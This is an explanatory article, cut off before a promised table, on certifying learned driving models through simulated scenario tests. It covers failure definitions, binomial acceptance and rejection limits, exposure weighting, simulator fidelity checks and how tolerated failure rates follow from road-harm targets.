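# Certifying a learned driving model by its failure rate: acceptance limits, rejection limits and the band between them

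## What a failure-rate test of a driving model measures

Failure-rate certification is used to decide whether software may drive a car on public roads. A certifier runs the software through many traffic situations, mostly in simulation, and counts the share it fails. Depending on that share, the certifier approves the software, refuses it or returns it to the developer. This is similar to sampling inspection, in which a factory's customer measures some of the parts in a batch to decide whether to accept it. Certifying driving software is more complicated because traffic situations are endless, there is no agreed mix of them, and the developer can change the software between inspections.

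### Why certifiers sample behaviour instead of reading code

A learned driving model is software whose driving decisions come wholly or largely from a trained neural network. In conventional driver-assistance software, an engineer writes a rule that the car brakes if the gap to the car ahead falls below a set distance. A reviewer can find that rule in the code, dispute the distance and check whether another rule overrides it. A neural network instead does arithmetic on sensor data using millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs match recorded driving or earn a high score in a simulator. No line of code or single weight represents "brake", and the car's response when another car swerves in front of it depends on a great many weights at once.

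The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on assuring autonomous systems, says that evidence about a learned model can come from running it or from analysing the trained network mathematically without running it. It adds that learned models can be hard to analyse because they lack explainability.

Mathematical analysis works on small problems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) used a verification program to check a neural controller against a formal safety specification for two cars on a simulated highway. A successful proof would have ruled out a crash between the two cars on a trip of any length, which no amount of sampling can do. Instead, the program took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of input in which the controller broke the specification. Such a proof also needs an exact mathematical statement of safe behaviour, which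 is far harder to write for camera images of a city street than for the positions and speeds of two cars.

So certifiers rely on observing what the model does. Testing can expose faults that nobody would have thought to look for. In an experiment in *VERIFAI* (2019), an automatic search through simulated scenes found that a network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange, and the test car crashed. A thousand tests with cones and only grey cars would not have revealed that fault.

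Ordinary road driving produces such observations too slowly. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, give a British rate of one police-reported accident every 2.4 million miles in 2016. They argued that showing on the road that a system even matches human drivers would take billions of varied miles, and that any change to the software could force the developer to start again. Scenario-based assessment has since become the dominant answer to that problem, according to the literature review in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026).

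### Who certifies, and what approval permits

Vehicle law has traditionally required drivers to pass a test and machines to meet technical standards. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) concludes that neither approach suits a vehicle whose software does the driving. In practice, the bodies that approve machines have taken on the job of assessing these vehicles.

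Under type approval, a public authority must approve a design before anyone may sell it. In Europe, according to Koopman and colleagues, an approval authority issues the certificate and a technical service carries out the tests, though in the United Kingdom the Vehicle Certification Agency does both. One production sample represents the whole type. Once the type is certified, the manufacturer can register, sell and put into service any number of copies, unless the law sets a limit. (The European Union has since replaced the directive they describe with Regulation 2018/858.) The EU has limited approval of fully automated vehicles to small series. An amendment reproduced on Europalov begins to lift that limit with automated valet parking, subject to extra safety requirements that include validation through selected scenarios.

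The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer is the certifier. No authority approves the design in advance. The manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the standards and is accountable for that declaration afterwards.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted matching rules for automated driving under two treaties, giving both systems a common text. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement will admit one another's approved vehicles without further controls, while the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use for these rules, provides no mutual recognition. Countries in the 1998 agreement may apply the rules through self-certification or their own type approval, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary. The 1958 version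 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Neither text specifies a failure rate. According to a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, in a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) reports that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard is not yet a number, so a certifier who sets a limit on the failure rate is choosing one piece of evidence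 among several and has to be able to defend the limit.

### Scenarios and the domain they come from

Certifiers approve a driving model only for an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the vehicle is permitted to drive itself. One model's domain might be motorways in daylight and dry weather at up to 130 km/h, while another's might be a few districts of one city at any hour. The domain determines which conditions belong in the test. The motorway model's test can safely leave out snow only if the vehicle does not drive itself in snow.

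Within the domain, testers describe traffic as scenarios, at three levels of detail that come from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, adopt the same levels for a scenario library meant for type approval. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value, so that a simulator can run it. Here is a car cutting in, at each level, with invented numbers:

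| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the test vehicle's lane, a short way ahead of it. |
| Logical | Test vehicle at 80 to 130 km/h; other car 5 to 40 km/h slower; gap of 10 to 60 m as it enters the lane; lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds. |
| Concrete | Test vehicle at 110 km/h; other car at 85 km/h; gap of 25 m; lane change lasting 3 seconds. |

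In the concrete version the test vehicle closes at about 7 metres per second, so it has 3.6 seconds before contact if neither car changes speed, and gentle braking is enough. The same ranges also allow a much harsher case, with a gap of 10 m and a speed difference of 40 km/h, where contact comes in 0.9 seconds. With 60 m and 5 km/h, the test vehicle has 43 seconds and hardly needs to react. All three cases count as "a car cutting in". Ten values for each of the four quantities would make 10,000 concrete scenarios, and a tester who favours small gaps will record more failures with the same model than one who favours large gaps.

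### The invalidation rate

The invalidation rate is the share of scenarios that the model fails. If a certifier runs 2,000 concrete scenarios and the model fails 18, the observed rate is 0.9%. The true rate is the share the model would fail in unlimited testing on scenarios from the same source, such as a database, a random draw from logical ranges, or a set of recorded drives. The true rate cannot be observed, so the observed rate serves as an estimate of it. Another 2,000 scenarios from the same source might produce 15 failures or 26.

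The true failure rate depends on both the model and the source of the test scenarios. Replacing half the mild cut-ins with harsh ones raises the rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

"Invalidation rate" is not an established term, and researchers report the same quantity, or its complement, under different names. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports 2,723 "failure scenarios" in 10,000, an invalidation rate of 27.2%. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a "success rate", the percentage of test drives that reach the goal, so the invalidation rate is 100% minus the success rate. Former Voyage executive Oliver Cameron once proposed a public "driver readiness score" that would include the percentage of scenarios passed in simulation, according to Automotive Testing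 Technology International.

Other measures resemble a failure rate but need conversion. The test generator in *scenoRITA* (2021) records safety and comfort "violations", and one scenario can contain up to four, so 40 violations could mean anywhere from 10 to 40 failed scenarios. Companies also estimate collision rates from simulated driving, as engineers at the robotaxi developer Zoox describe in *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024). These rates may be per mile rather than per scenario, and they leave out failures without a collision, such as stopping in a live lane without being hit. A certifier should ask the developer for the number of scenarios run, the number failed and the definition of a failure.

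### A three-way rule and what it leaves open

The simplest rule for using the invalidation rate has three outcomes. Accept the model if the observed rate is below one share, reject it if the rate is above a second and higher share, and send it back for retraining if the rate falls between them. The attraction is obvious enough: anyone can apply the rule, and a developer knows in advance where it stands. But a bare pair of percentages does not settle which scenarios the share refers to, how many of them the certifier must run, or how sure the certifier can be of the verdict. (A result in the middle is ambiguous too, since it can mean a mediocre model or a test too short to tell.)

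The choice of scenarios can affect a measured failure rate more than anything else does. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its learned controller looked highly reliable under its training conditions, which typically means one road surface and one starting state. When the researchers varied friction, weather and starting state over 1,152 trials in the simulator CARLA, only 16.9% of the trials were acceptable, an invalidation rate of 83.1%. The 27.2% in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* also needs caution, because a second learning program generated the scenarios and learned to produce as many failures as it could. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic.

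A small test can easily miss a model's failures. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* used 55 test drives, which is reasonable for comparing training methods but far too few for certification. Even if all 55 were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would complete them without a failure 58% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 5% would do so 6% of the time. The type of scenario matters as well as the count. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many camera frames researchers need to reach a stable judgement about a driving model. Fourteen frames were enough to show that changes in lighting affected every model more than the presence of a pedestrian did. Judging whether a model handles a hazard takes hundreds of frames in which the driver needs to react. A large test made up mostly of uneventful scenes can therefore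 contain too few of these frames to show how the model handles hazards.

A certifier can calculate how sure to be of a test's result. In the example used throughout, a certifier tests a model on 2,000 independent scenarios, meaning that each is drawn separately from the source and the result of one gives no information about the result of another. The tolerated rate, the highest true invalidation rate at which the certifier is willing to approve a model, is 1%, or 20 failures in 2,000. The certifier allows at most a 5% chance of false acceptance, which is approving a model whose true rate is above 1%, and at most a 5% chance of false rejection, which is refusing a model whose true rate is below 1%.

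Suppose the certifier simply draws the line at the tolerated rate and approves any model with 20 failures or fewer. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every scenario carries the same independent chance of failure, yields these results:

| True rate | Average number of failures | Chance of approval (20 or fewer) | Chance of refusal (21 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
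| 0.8% | 16 | 87% | 13% |
| 1.0% | 20 | 56% | 44% |
| 1.2% | 24 | 24% | 76% |
| 1.5% | 30 | 3% | 97% |

Suppose a certifier tolerates a failure rate of 1% and approves any model that fails at most 20 of 2,000 scenarios. A model with a true failure rate of 1.2% is still approved about one time in four, and a model with a rate of 0.8% is rejected about one time in eight. The chance of a wrong verdict rises to nearly 56% for models just above 1% and nearly 44% for models just below it, although the certifier meant to allow only 5%. Changing the limit does not help, because fewer false acceptances then mean more false rejections. With 2,000 scenarios, the certifier can keep both errors to 5% only by setting an acceptance limit below 20 failures and a rejection limit above 20, and giving no final verdict on results between them.

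## Deciding which scenarios count and what counts as a failure

Each of the 2,000 runs in the example ends in a pass or a failure, so the certifier has to choose the 2,000 situations and define a failure before the test begins. Changing either choice can move the same model's failure rate from well under 1% to well over it.

### Rules that allow no breach and rules that count

Myers and Saigol distinguish two kinds of scoring rule. A prescriptive rule names something the vehicle must never do, such as cause a collision while everyone else on the road is behaving reasonably, and one breach in one concrete scenario fails the whole system. A risk-based rule gives each run a severity level rather than a pass or fail. Their example uses the four levels in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which range from S0 (cosmetic damage) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).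 The certifier runs the same functional scenario many times, works out what share of runs reached each level, and compares it with a tolerated share.

Their proposal covers five expectations of a good driver:

| Expectation | Scoring rule |
|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive: no collisions where other road users behave reasonably |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based: severity of any collision |
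| Obey traffic rules | Prescriptive if others behave reasonably, otherwise risk-based |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based, always less severe than a collision |
| Behave considerately | Risk-based |

Some failure criteria cannot be absolute. People cross a solid line to avoid a crash, and nobody prosecutes them. Other drivers also cause crashes that no vehicle could avoid, although a careful one might be going more slowly on impact. Myers and Saigol considered comparing the vehicle with a reference driving program in every scenario, which would settle such cases automatically. They decided against it because the regulator would have to build and verify its own driving program, and developers would have to make theirs behave much like it.

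Tolerating a certain share of breaches suits the risk-based rules. Following somewhat too closely in 20 of 2,000 runs is ordinary driving, but hitting a stationary vehicle in plain view would be a defect even at that 1% rate. The certifier should therefore leave breaches of prescriptive rules out of the invalidation rate and list them separately, and a single breach on that list should be enough to stop approval.

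The zero-tolerance rule takes no account of the length of the test, so the same software is more likely to fail a longer one. A model that causes a collision in 0.05% of scenarios has a 37% chance of completing 2,000 of them without one, but less than a 1% chance of completing 10,000. The rule is still useful because each breach points to a flaw that somebody can investigate, but a clean record over 2,000 runs is weak evidence that the model never causes collisions. Myers and Saigol leave open whether a regulator should ever approve a system with a known flaw. That question is harder for a learned driving model because it has no faulty line of code to correct.

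The risk-based rules set a limit at each severity level that covers that level and everything worse. Otherwise, replacing a safety-margin failure with a crash would improve a vehicle's safety-margin figure. The invalidation rate is the share of runs at or above a single severity level, which the certifier picks. Suppose one model has 20 failures in 2,000 runs, all short following distances, and another has 18 short following distances and two S3 crashes in the same number of runs, each crash after another driver's mistake. Both have an invalidation rate of 1%, so the certifier also needs the count at each level to tell them apart.

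Researchers sometimes report how severe the failures were as well as how many there were. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), for example, tests a controller that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The car's peak rate of rotation averaged 181 degrees per second in rejected trials and 150 in accepted ones, so the controller also handled the car more violently when it failed. Peak rotation rate is only a partial substitute for a severity level, because it measures strain on the vehicle rather than injury and the trials involved no other traffic.

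### Turning "too close" into a number

A computer can score thousands of runs only if somebody has turned words such as "reasonable" and "safe margin" into calculations. A well-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its safe following distance is the gap that lets the rear car stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

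d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

In the cut-in from the previous section, the test vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h and the other car at 85 km/h, with a gap of 25 m. If the response takes half a second, with a at 2, b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 105 m. The test vehicle is therefore 80 m too close as soon as the other car arrives, before it can react, even though gentle braking is enough to handle the situation. A certifier who counts every moment below the safe distance as a failure will fail every model on this scenario. Mobileye's scheme avoids this because its judgement is based on whether the vehicle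 then responded properly, and it holds responsible whichever road user behaved unreasonably.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, the 2020 study with 2,723 failures in 10,000 runs, used such a check. A car approached a pedestrian crossing, and the run counted as a failure if the car was closer to the pedestrian than the safe distance for at least a quarter of the time steps. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the quarter arbitrarily. The rule has no separate clause for hitting the pedestrian, so a run could end in a collision and still count as a success if the unsafe part was short. The 27.2% failure rate is therefore neither a crash rate nor an upper limit on one.

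The J-turn researchers scored the same 1,152 trials under two definitions of success. Their own test accepted a trial if the car turned within 10 degrees of 180 while the controller was active, and had stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed back control. The score built into their test software allowed an error of up to 25 degrees, kept measuring after the handover, and rejected any trial with a collision flag. Their own test accepted 195 trials (16.9%) and the built-in score accepted 156 (13.5%), but only 80 trials passed both.

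Which settings looked safe also depended on the definition. Under the built-in score, the best result, 54.2%, came from a combination of settings with which no car completed the turn in time. The typical car in those trials stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted through the rest of the turn after the handover. Another 73 trials failed the built-in score only because the simulator had raised collision flags while resetting the scene. A certifier who compared only the two totals would have seen a difference of about three percentage points and might have concluded that the definition hardly mattered.

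It helps to record runs and score them in separate steps. In the trial version that Myers and Saigol built, the simulator writes speeds and positions to a file and a separate script applies the rules, so a certifier can correct a faulty definition and rescore every run without repeating the simulations. However, a developer can also try definitions until one gives a good figure. The certifier should therefore settle the definition before anyone sees results and, if it later needs correcting, publish the figures from before and after the correction.

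### Scenarios nobody could pass, and scenarios anybody would

Even with a sound definition of failure, the failure rate is misleading if the scenarios are impossible or trivial. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) traces false rejections to scenarios that demand more braking or acceleration than the vehicle can deliver, and false acceptances to scenarios with very loose requirements. In its example, the vehicle reaches a green light without having to change speed, so a pass doesn't show whether the model drove well or recklessly.

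The cut-in ranges in the previous section include impossible cases. At the harsh end, the gap is 10 m and the other car is 40 km/h slower. If the test vehicle takes half a second to respond, it has 4.4 m left and would have to brake at nearly 14 metres per second squared to avoid contact. Tyres on dry asphalt can manage about 8 to 10. Counting these runs as failures raises every model's failure rate equally. Deleting them would leave out something real drivers do and hide differences in severity, since one model may hit the other car at half the speed of another. It is better to keep such runs, score them by severity and leave them out of the failure count.

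*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the choice of scenarios can change a verdict. The researchers tested four learned driving models in two very different ways. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, sends a model along routes through simulated towns and combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. CCTest, the researchers' own method, uses short scenes with only a few vehicles. It measures how hard the vehicle can brake and accelerate under each model, then arranges the scene so that a safe solution only just exists. Every moving vehicle in the scene runs the model under test, so any collision reflects on that model.

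On the Leaderboard, InterFuser came first on all four sets of routes and Transfuser second. The researchers then assigned blame for each accident in ordinary traffic. Transfuser had caused 37 and the other three models 14 each, though one of the three, LMDrive, finished only 24% to 54% of its route on three of the sets, so its 14 came from much less driving. Background vehicles had caused the remaining 25 of the 104 accidents, and the Leaderboard deducted points for these as for any other, so its ranking did not reflect fault.

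A certifier who relied on either CCTest or the Leaderboard alone would have missed a serious defect. CCTest found collisions at merges with all four models, where the Leaderboard had recorded none for three of them. But CCTest's results hid a much simpler fault until the researchers looked more closely. InterFuser and MILE, the fourth model, drove through traffic lights whatever the colour. They still did well in CCTest's traffic-light scenes, which cover only lights that are about to change, when crossing is often the right decision. The Leaderboard did detect this fault, recording up to 1.71 traffic-light violations per kilometre for MILE.

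A certifier cannot test only the hard cases and assume that a model which passes them will handle easier ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, each of the four models failed at least one case after passing a harder version of it. Results also varied between repeats. InterFuser received four different verdicts in five runs of one merging scene, ranging from safe driving to an accident. Part of the variation came from CARLA, which can feed a model different sensor data for an identical situation. For a count like the one in the running example, the certifier should run each scenario once and keep that result, because repeats of one scenario are not independent and rerunning only the failures would bias the failure rate downwards.

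### How the choice of scenarios produces the rate

In the 2020 study, the learning program that searched for failures controlled the pedestrian, choosing a new walking speed at every time step, from standing still up to 10 metres per second, a sprinter's pace. After about 2,000 runs, it had largely learned how to get in the car's way. The 27.2% therefore averages an early phase of random walking and a long phase of learned obstruction. A longer search would have changed the proportions and probably the rate. The car used a basic collision-avoidance function supplied with CARLA that could detect objects up to 10 m away. These conditions mean the figure can't be treated as typical of learned driving models.

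*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* tested J-turns in every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards, so fog counts as much as clear weather. It also varied two of the controller's own settings, the reversing speed at which it starts to steer and the angle at which it begins to straighten up. A controller in use would have one combination of these settings, presumably a good one, but six of the twelve combinations tested never produced an accepted trial, and the best had an acceptance rate of 56.2%.

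A quarter of the trials began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road. All of them failed, most likely because the suspension was still settling, a condition drivers don't meet on real roads. Without those trials, the acceptance rate would be 22.6%, still far below the 90.11% under training conditions. The 83.1% failure rate across all trials does not mean that the controller would fail that often on any particular road.

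The researchers also replayed a search over their finished grid to see how many trials it would need to find the boundary between success and failure. The search visited 631 of the 1,152 trials, and 181 of those (28.7%) were acceptances. This rate differs from the 16.9% only because the selection of trials changed; the controller, the grid and the pass rule were the same.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, connect this to an old distinction in software engineering. Debug testing looks for faults and can choose its cases in any way that finds them. Acceptance testing estimates how reliable the software is, and for that the tester has to know how often each case arises in use. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would show itself about once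 in 5,000 years of operation. A search that uncovers many faults of that kind may leave the system hardly any safer after the repairs. (They also show that a search does not always find more of the faults that matter. If failures cluster in a common situation, random driving can reach them sooner than a test that divides its effort evenly between common and rare ones.)

So results from a search for hard cases belong in a list of defects for the developer. They can count toward the invalidation rate only if the tester knows how much more often the search produced each case than traffic would, and corrects for the difference by importance sampling.

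### Weighting by exposure

Suppose the 2,000 scenarios in the running example come from three functional scenarios. The tester has run more of the difficult ones than real driving would supply, which makes sense, since long stretches of car-following reveal little. Exposure, meaning how often each kind of scenario arises, can restore the proportions afterwards:

| Functional scenario | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Exposure | Contribution to weighted rate |
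|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18 points |
| Cut-ins | 500 | 10 | 2% | 9% | 0.18 points |
| Pedestrian crossings | 500 | 30 | 6% | 1% | 0.06 points |
| All | 2,000 | 42 | 2.1% unweighted | 100% | 0.42% weighted |

The weighted rate is the sum of each failure rate multiplied by its exposure. Zhao and colleagues give the same formula for the probability that a model fails a scenario drawn at random from its operational design domain. The formula works only if the concrete scenarios within each kind occur at their real frequencies, so the 500 cut-ins must contain mild and harsh ones in the proportions found on the road. Myers and Saigol also require this, but let the tester choose how many runs to give each functional scenario.

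The unweighted failure rate of 2.1% is more than twice the tolerated rate of 1%, while the weighted rate is less than half of it. The unweighted rate depends heavily on how the tester divided the runs among scenarios. With 1,600 car-following runs, 200 cut-ins and 200 pedestrian crossings, the same model would average about 19 failures, a rate of 0.96%, so a developer who could choose the split could determine whether the model passes.

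The 0.42% is the better estimate of how often the model fails in use, but it barely reflects failures at pedestrian crossings. This model fails one crossing in 17. If it failed six in ten, the weighted rate would still be only 0.96%. Failures at crossings are also likely to be among the most severe, and the weighting does not account for severity. This is a good reason to hold each functional scenario to its own limit, as Myers and Saigol do, deriving the limit from the scenario's exposure and a tolerated level of risk. An overall weighted rate can supplement those limits but should not replace them.

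The weighted figure is also less certain than a rate from 2,000 runs would normally be, because car-following scenarios carry 90% of the weight and their failure rate is estimated from only two failures. If the true car-following rate were 0.6%, three times what the test found, the true weighted rate would be 0.78%, yet 1,000 runs would still produce two or fewer failures about 6% of the time. A certifier therefore cannot turn 0.42% back into "8 failures in 2,000" and compare that with binomial limits, which are valid only if every scenario came from a single source in its natural proportions.

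Drawing the scenarios in natural proportions removes that difficulty and gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it makes the test poor at detecting the most important weakness, failures at pedestrian crossings. The certifier would run 1,800 car-following scenarios, 180 cut-ins and 20 pedestrian crossings, and expect 8.4 failures in total. A model that fails 6% of crossings would have a 29% chance of getting through all 20 without a failure.

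Exposure figures need as much scrutiny as failure counts because they come in two forms that are easy to confuse. Myers and Saigol allow either occurrences per hour or a share of driving time. Suppose the 90%, 9% and 1% are shares of time, and that a car-following scenario lasts 60 seconds while each of the others lasts 10. As shares of the scenarios a car meets, they become 60%, 36% and 4%, and the weighted failure rate rises from 0.42% to 1.08%, just over the limit. The certifier should ask for exposure in the same unit as the failure rate, here per scenario.

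The shares also apply to only one operational design domain. In a city centre where 20% of scenarios are pedestrian crossings, 20% are cut-ins and 60% are car-following, the same model would have a weighted failure rate of 1.72%. A developer who wants approval for a new district may therefore need to recalculate the rate, even if the software and its test results are unchanged.

### Errors in the simulator

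So far we have treated a simulated failure as if it were a failure on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check this, called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A developer runs a limited number of scenarios on the road and comparable ones in simulation, then checks whether the two failure rates are within a chosen tolerance of each other, at a chosen confidence level. If they aren't, the developer adds simulated runs to reduce the effect of chance. If that isn't enough, the developer improves the simulator and starts the comparison again. If this also fails, the developer reports the smallest tolerance the simulator can meet. Once a simulator passes, the developer can use it for large-scale testing, repeating the check as data arrive from vehicles in service.

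Their worked example, which uses invented numbers, sets a tolerance of two percentage points and a confidence of 95%. On the road, 17 of 500 scenarios end in a near-miss, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator fails twice before it passes:

| Stage | Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Gap from the road rate | Probability of a gap within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 1.15 points | 0.83 |
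| More simulated runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 0.85 points | 0.91 |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | 0.50 points | just over 0.95 |

The simulator fails the first comparison even though the gap is well inside two points, because 500 road scenarios give only a rough estimate of the road rate. That small sample accounts for about 86% of the variance in the comparison. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, no number of extra simulated runs could have raised the probability above about 0.85. The probability is higher in the second row mainly because the additional runs happened to contain more near-misses.

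A tolerance of two percentage points is also useless for a decision at 1%, because a simulated failure rate of 0.5% would be compatible with a road rate of 2.5%. To hold the gap to 0.2 points with the same formula, a developer would need about 9,500 road scenarios for a model that fails 1% of them, even if the two observed rates agreed exactly and the developer could run unlimited simulated scenarios. Developers use simulation because road testing is slow, but this check requires them to collect most of their evidence on the road.

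Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulator can pass their test without representing the road accurately. The road sample may be unrepresentative, especially when failures are rare and a small sample contains none, and a simulator with a similar error would then match it. Equal failure rates may also come from quite different failures. In their example, the approved simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a failure rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That narrow range describes the simulator, and they say a developer also needs evidence about the quality of the physical models to apply it to the road. Their measure also treats a hazard missing from the simulation the same as a simulated failure that never happens on the road, although they note that the missing hazard is much worse.

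A simulator can be accurate on one measurement and inaccurate on another. The J-turn researchers repeated the manoeuvre twice with a real Mini Cooper, which turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But some simulated runs reached a sideways acceleration of about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, and the simulated body leaned only about a tenth as far as the real one. Two low-speed turns are weak evidence, but they give some support to defining failure by angle. A definition based on force or lean would have measured a fault in the simulator.

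Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Suppose a simulator reproduces the accident rate of one driving policy (the part of the software that decides what the car does) almost perfectly. The developer then replaces the policy with one that very occasionally makes an odd movement, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old policy never moved like that, so nobody had reason to check how the simulated drivers react to such movements. The simulator can miss these crashes completely and still be consistent with its earlier validation.

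Retraining a learned driving model changes its policy, so a comparison like that of Zhao and colleagues covers only the version that drove the 500 road scenarios. After retraining, the developer can reuse the evidence about tyres, brakes and sensors, but needs new evidence about how other road users respond to the new version, particularly in manoeuvres the earlier version never made.

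## Deriving the highest failure rate to tolerate

The running example has so far assumed a tolerated failure rate of 1%. To defend a figure like that, a certifier has to connect it to harm on the road, which people measure per hour or per kilometre of driving rather than per scenario. The conversion takes one division, but choosing how much harm to tolerate is harder, and regulators have mostly left that choice to the manufacturer.

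### From harm per hour to failures per run

Myers and Saigol start from a regulator's statement that no functional scenario should cause events of a given severity, or worse, more than λ times per hour of use. They divide λ by the exposure e, the number of times per hour that a typical vehicle meets the scenario:

tolerated rate = λ / e

The result is a share of concrete scenarios, so the certifier can compare it directly with the invalidation rate for that functional scenario.

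Suppose the target is one severe crash in 10 million hours. A vehicle that meets a scenario once an hour will meet it 10 million times in that period, so the tolerated rate of severe crashes is 1 in 10 million runs. If the vehicle meets the scenario only once in 1,000 hours, the number of encounters falls to 10,000 and the tolerated rate rises to 1 in 10,000 runs. The second limit is a thousand times looser, but it allows the same number of severe crashes per hour of driving.

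If the exposure figure is a share of driving time, the calculation also has to convert hours into test runs. If car-following takes up half of all driving time, dividing the same target by 0.5 gives two severe crashes in 10 million hours of car-following. If each test run lasts a minute, an hour contains 60 runs, so the tolerated rate is 1 in 300 million runs. Skipping the conversion would set the limit 60 times too high.

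An error in the exposure figure makes the limit wrong by the same factor. Suppose a developer has 5,000 hours of recorded traffic and the rare scenario appears in it five times. The best estimate is once in 1,000 hours, but the 95% range runs from once in about 430 hours to once in about 3,100 (calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events). The tolerated rate could then be as strict as 1 in 23,000 or as loose as 1 in 3,200. The cautious choice is to assume the highest exposure in that range and use the stricter limit.

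The model under test can also change its own exposure, meaning how often it encounters a situation. Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves long gaps. If they cut in twice as often as they would in front of a typical car, the tolerated failure rate per cut-in should be half as high, even though the longer gap makes each cut-in easier to handle.

### Why 1% can suit a near-miss but not a crash

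Suppose all 2,000 scenarios in the running example are merges onto a motorway, which the vehicle makes twice an hour. With invented targets for three levels of severity, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Tolerated frequency on the road | Tolerated rate per merge | Average number in 2,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin too small, or worse | Once in 50 hours | 1% | 20 |
| Any collision | Once in 100,000 hours | 1 in 200,000 | 0.01 |
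| Severe crash | Once in 10 million hours | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 |

So a 1% limit is defensible for merging a little too close to another car. A 5% limit would allow one such lapse every 10 hours, which is at least arguable. If the failure were a severe crash, a 1% limit would allow one every 50 hours. A 1% limit meets the severe-crash target only if the scenario arises at most once in 100,000 hours, and a 5% limit only if it arises at most once in 500,000 hours. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would encounter a once-in-100,000-hours scenario about once in 330 years.

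The 1% looks even worse when it covers a mixture of ordinary traffic. In the earlier exposure example, a car-following scenario lasted 60 seconds and the others 10. The average scenario in that mixture lasts 40 seconds, so a vehicle meets 90 scenarios an hour and, at a 1% failure rate, fails nearly once an hour. Few people would accept that for anything worse than a minor failure.

Myers and Saigol suggest measuring less serious outcomes where serious ones are too rare to measure. They rely on a workplace safety principle that the rates of minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. At the merge, a 1% rate of short margins meets the severe-crash target only if no more than one short margin in 200,000 turns into a severe crash. A certifier shouldn't take that ratio from human driving. A person who merges too close has usually seen the other car and can still react, whereas a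 learned driving model may have merged too close because it never detected the car.

### Dividing a total among scenario types

In Myers and Saigol's scheme, λ applies to each functional scenario separately. They compare a functional scenario to a hazard in traditional risk assessment, where each hazard commonly has its own limit. But 50 functional scenarios that each just meet a limit of one severe crash in 10 million hours add up to 50 severe crashes in 10 million hours. The total also depends on how finely the certifier divides the scenarios. If the certifier splits merges into equally common daytime and night-time merges, each type has half the exposure and so gets twice the tolerated rate. This split alone allows the vehicle to cause twice as many severe crashes at merges.

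A fixed total prevents this. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a risk budget, in which the exposure of each condition multiplied by its failure probability, summed over all conditions, must not exceed one overall limit. They illustrate it with the camera of an emergency braking system, dividing the budget among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The same method works for traffic scenarios. Here is a budget of one severe crash in 10 million hours, with invented exposures and shares:

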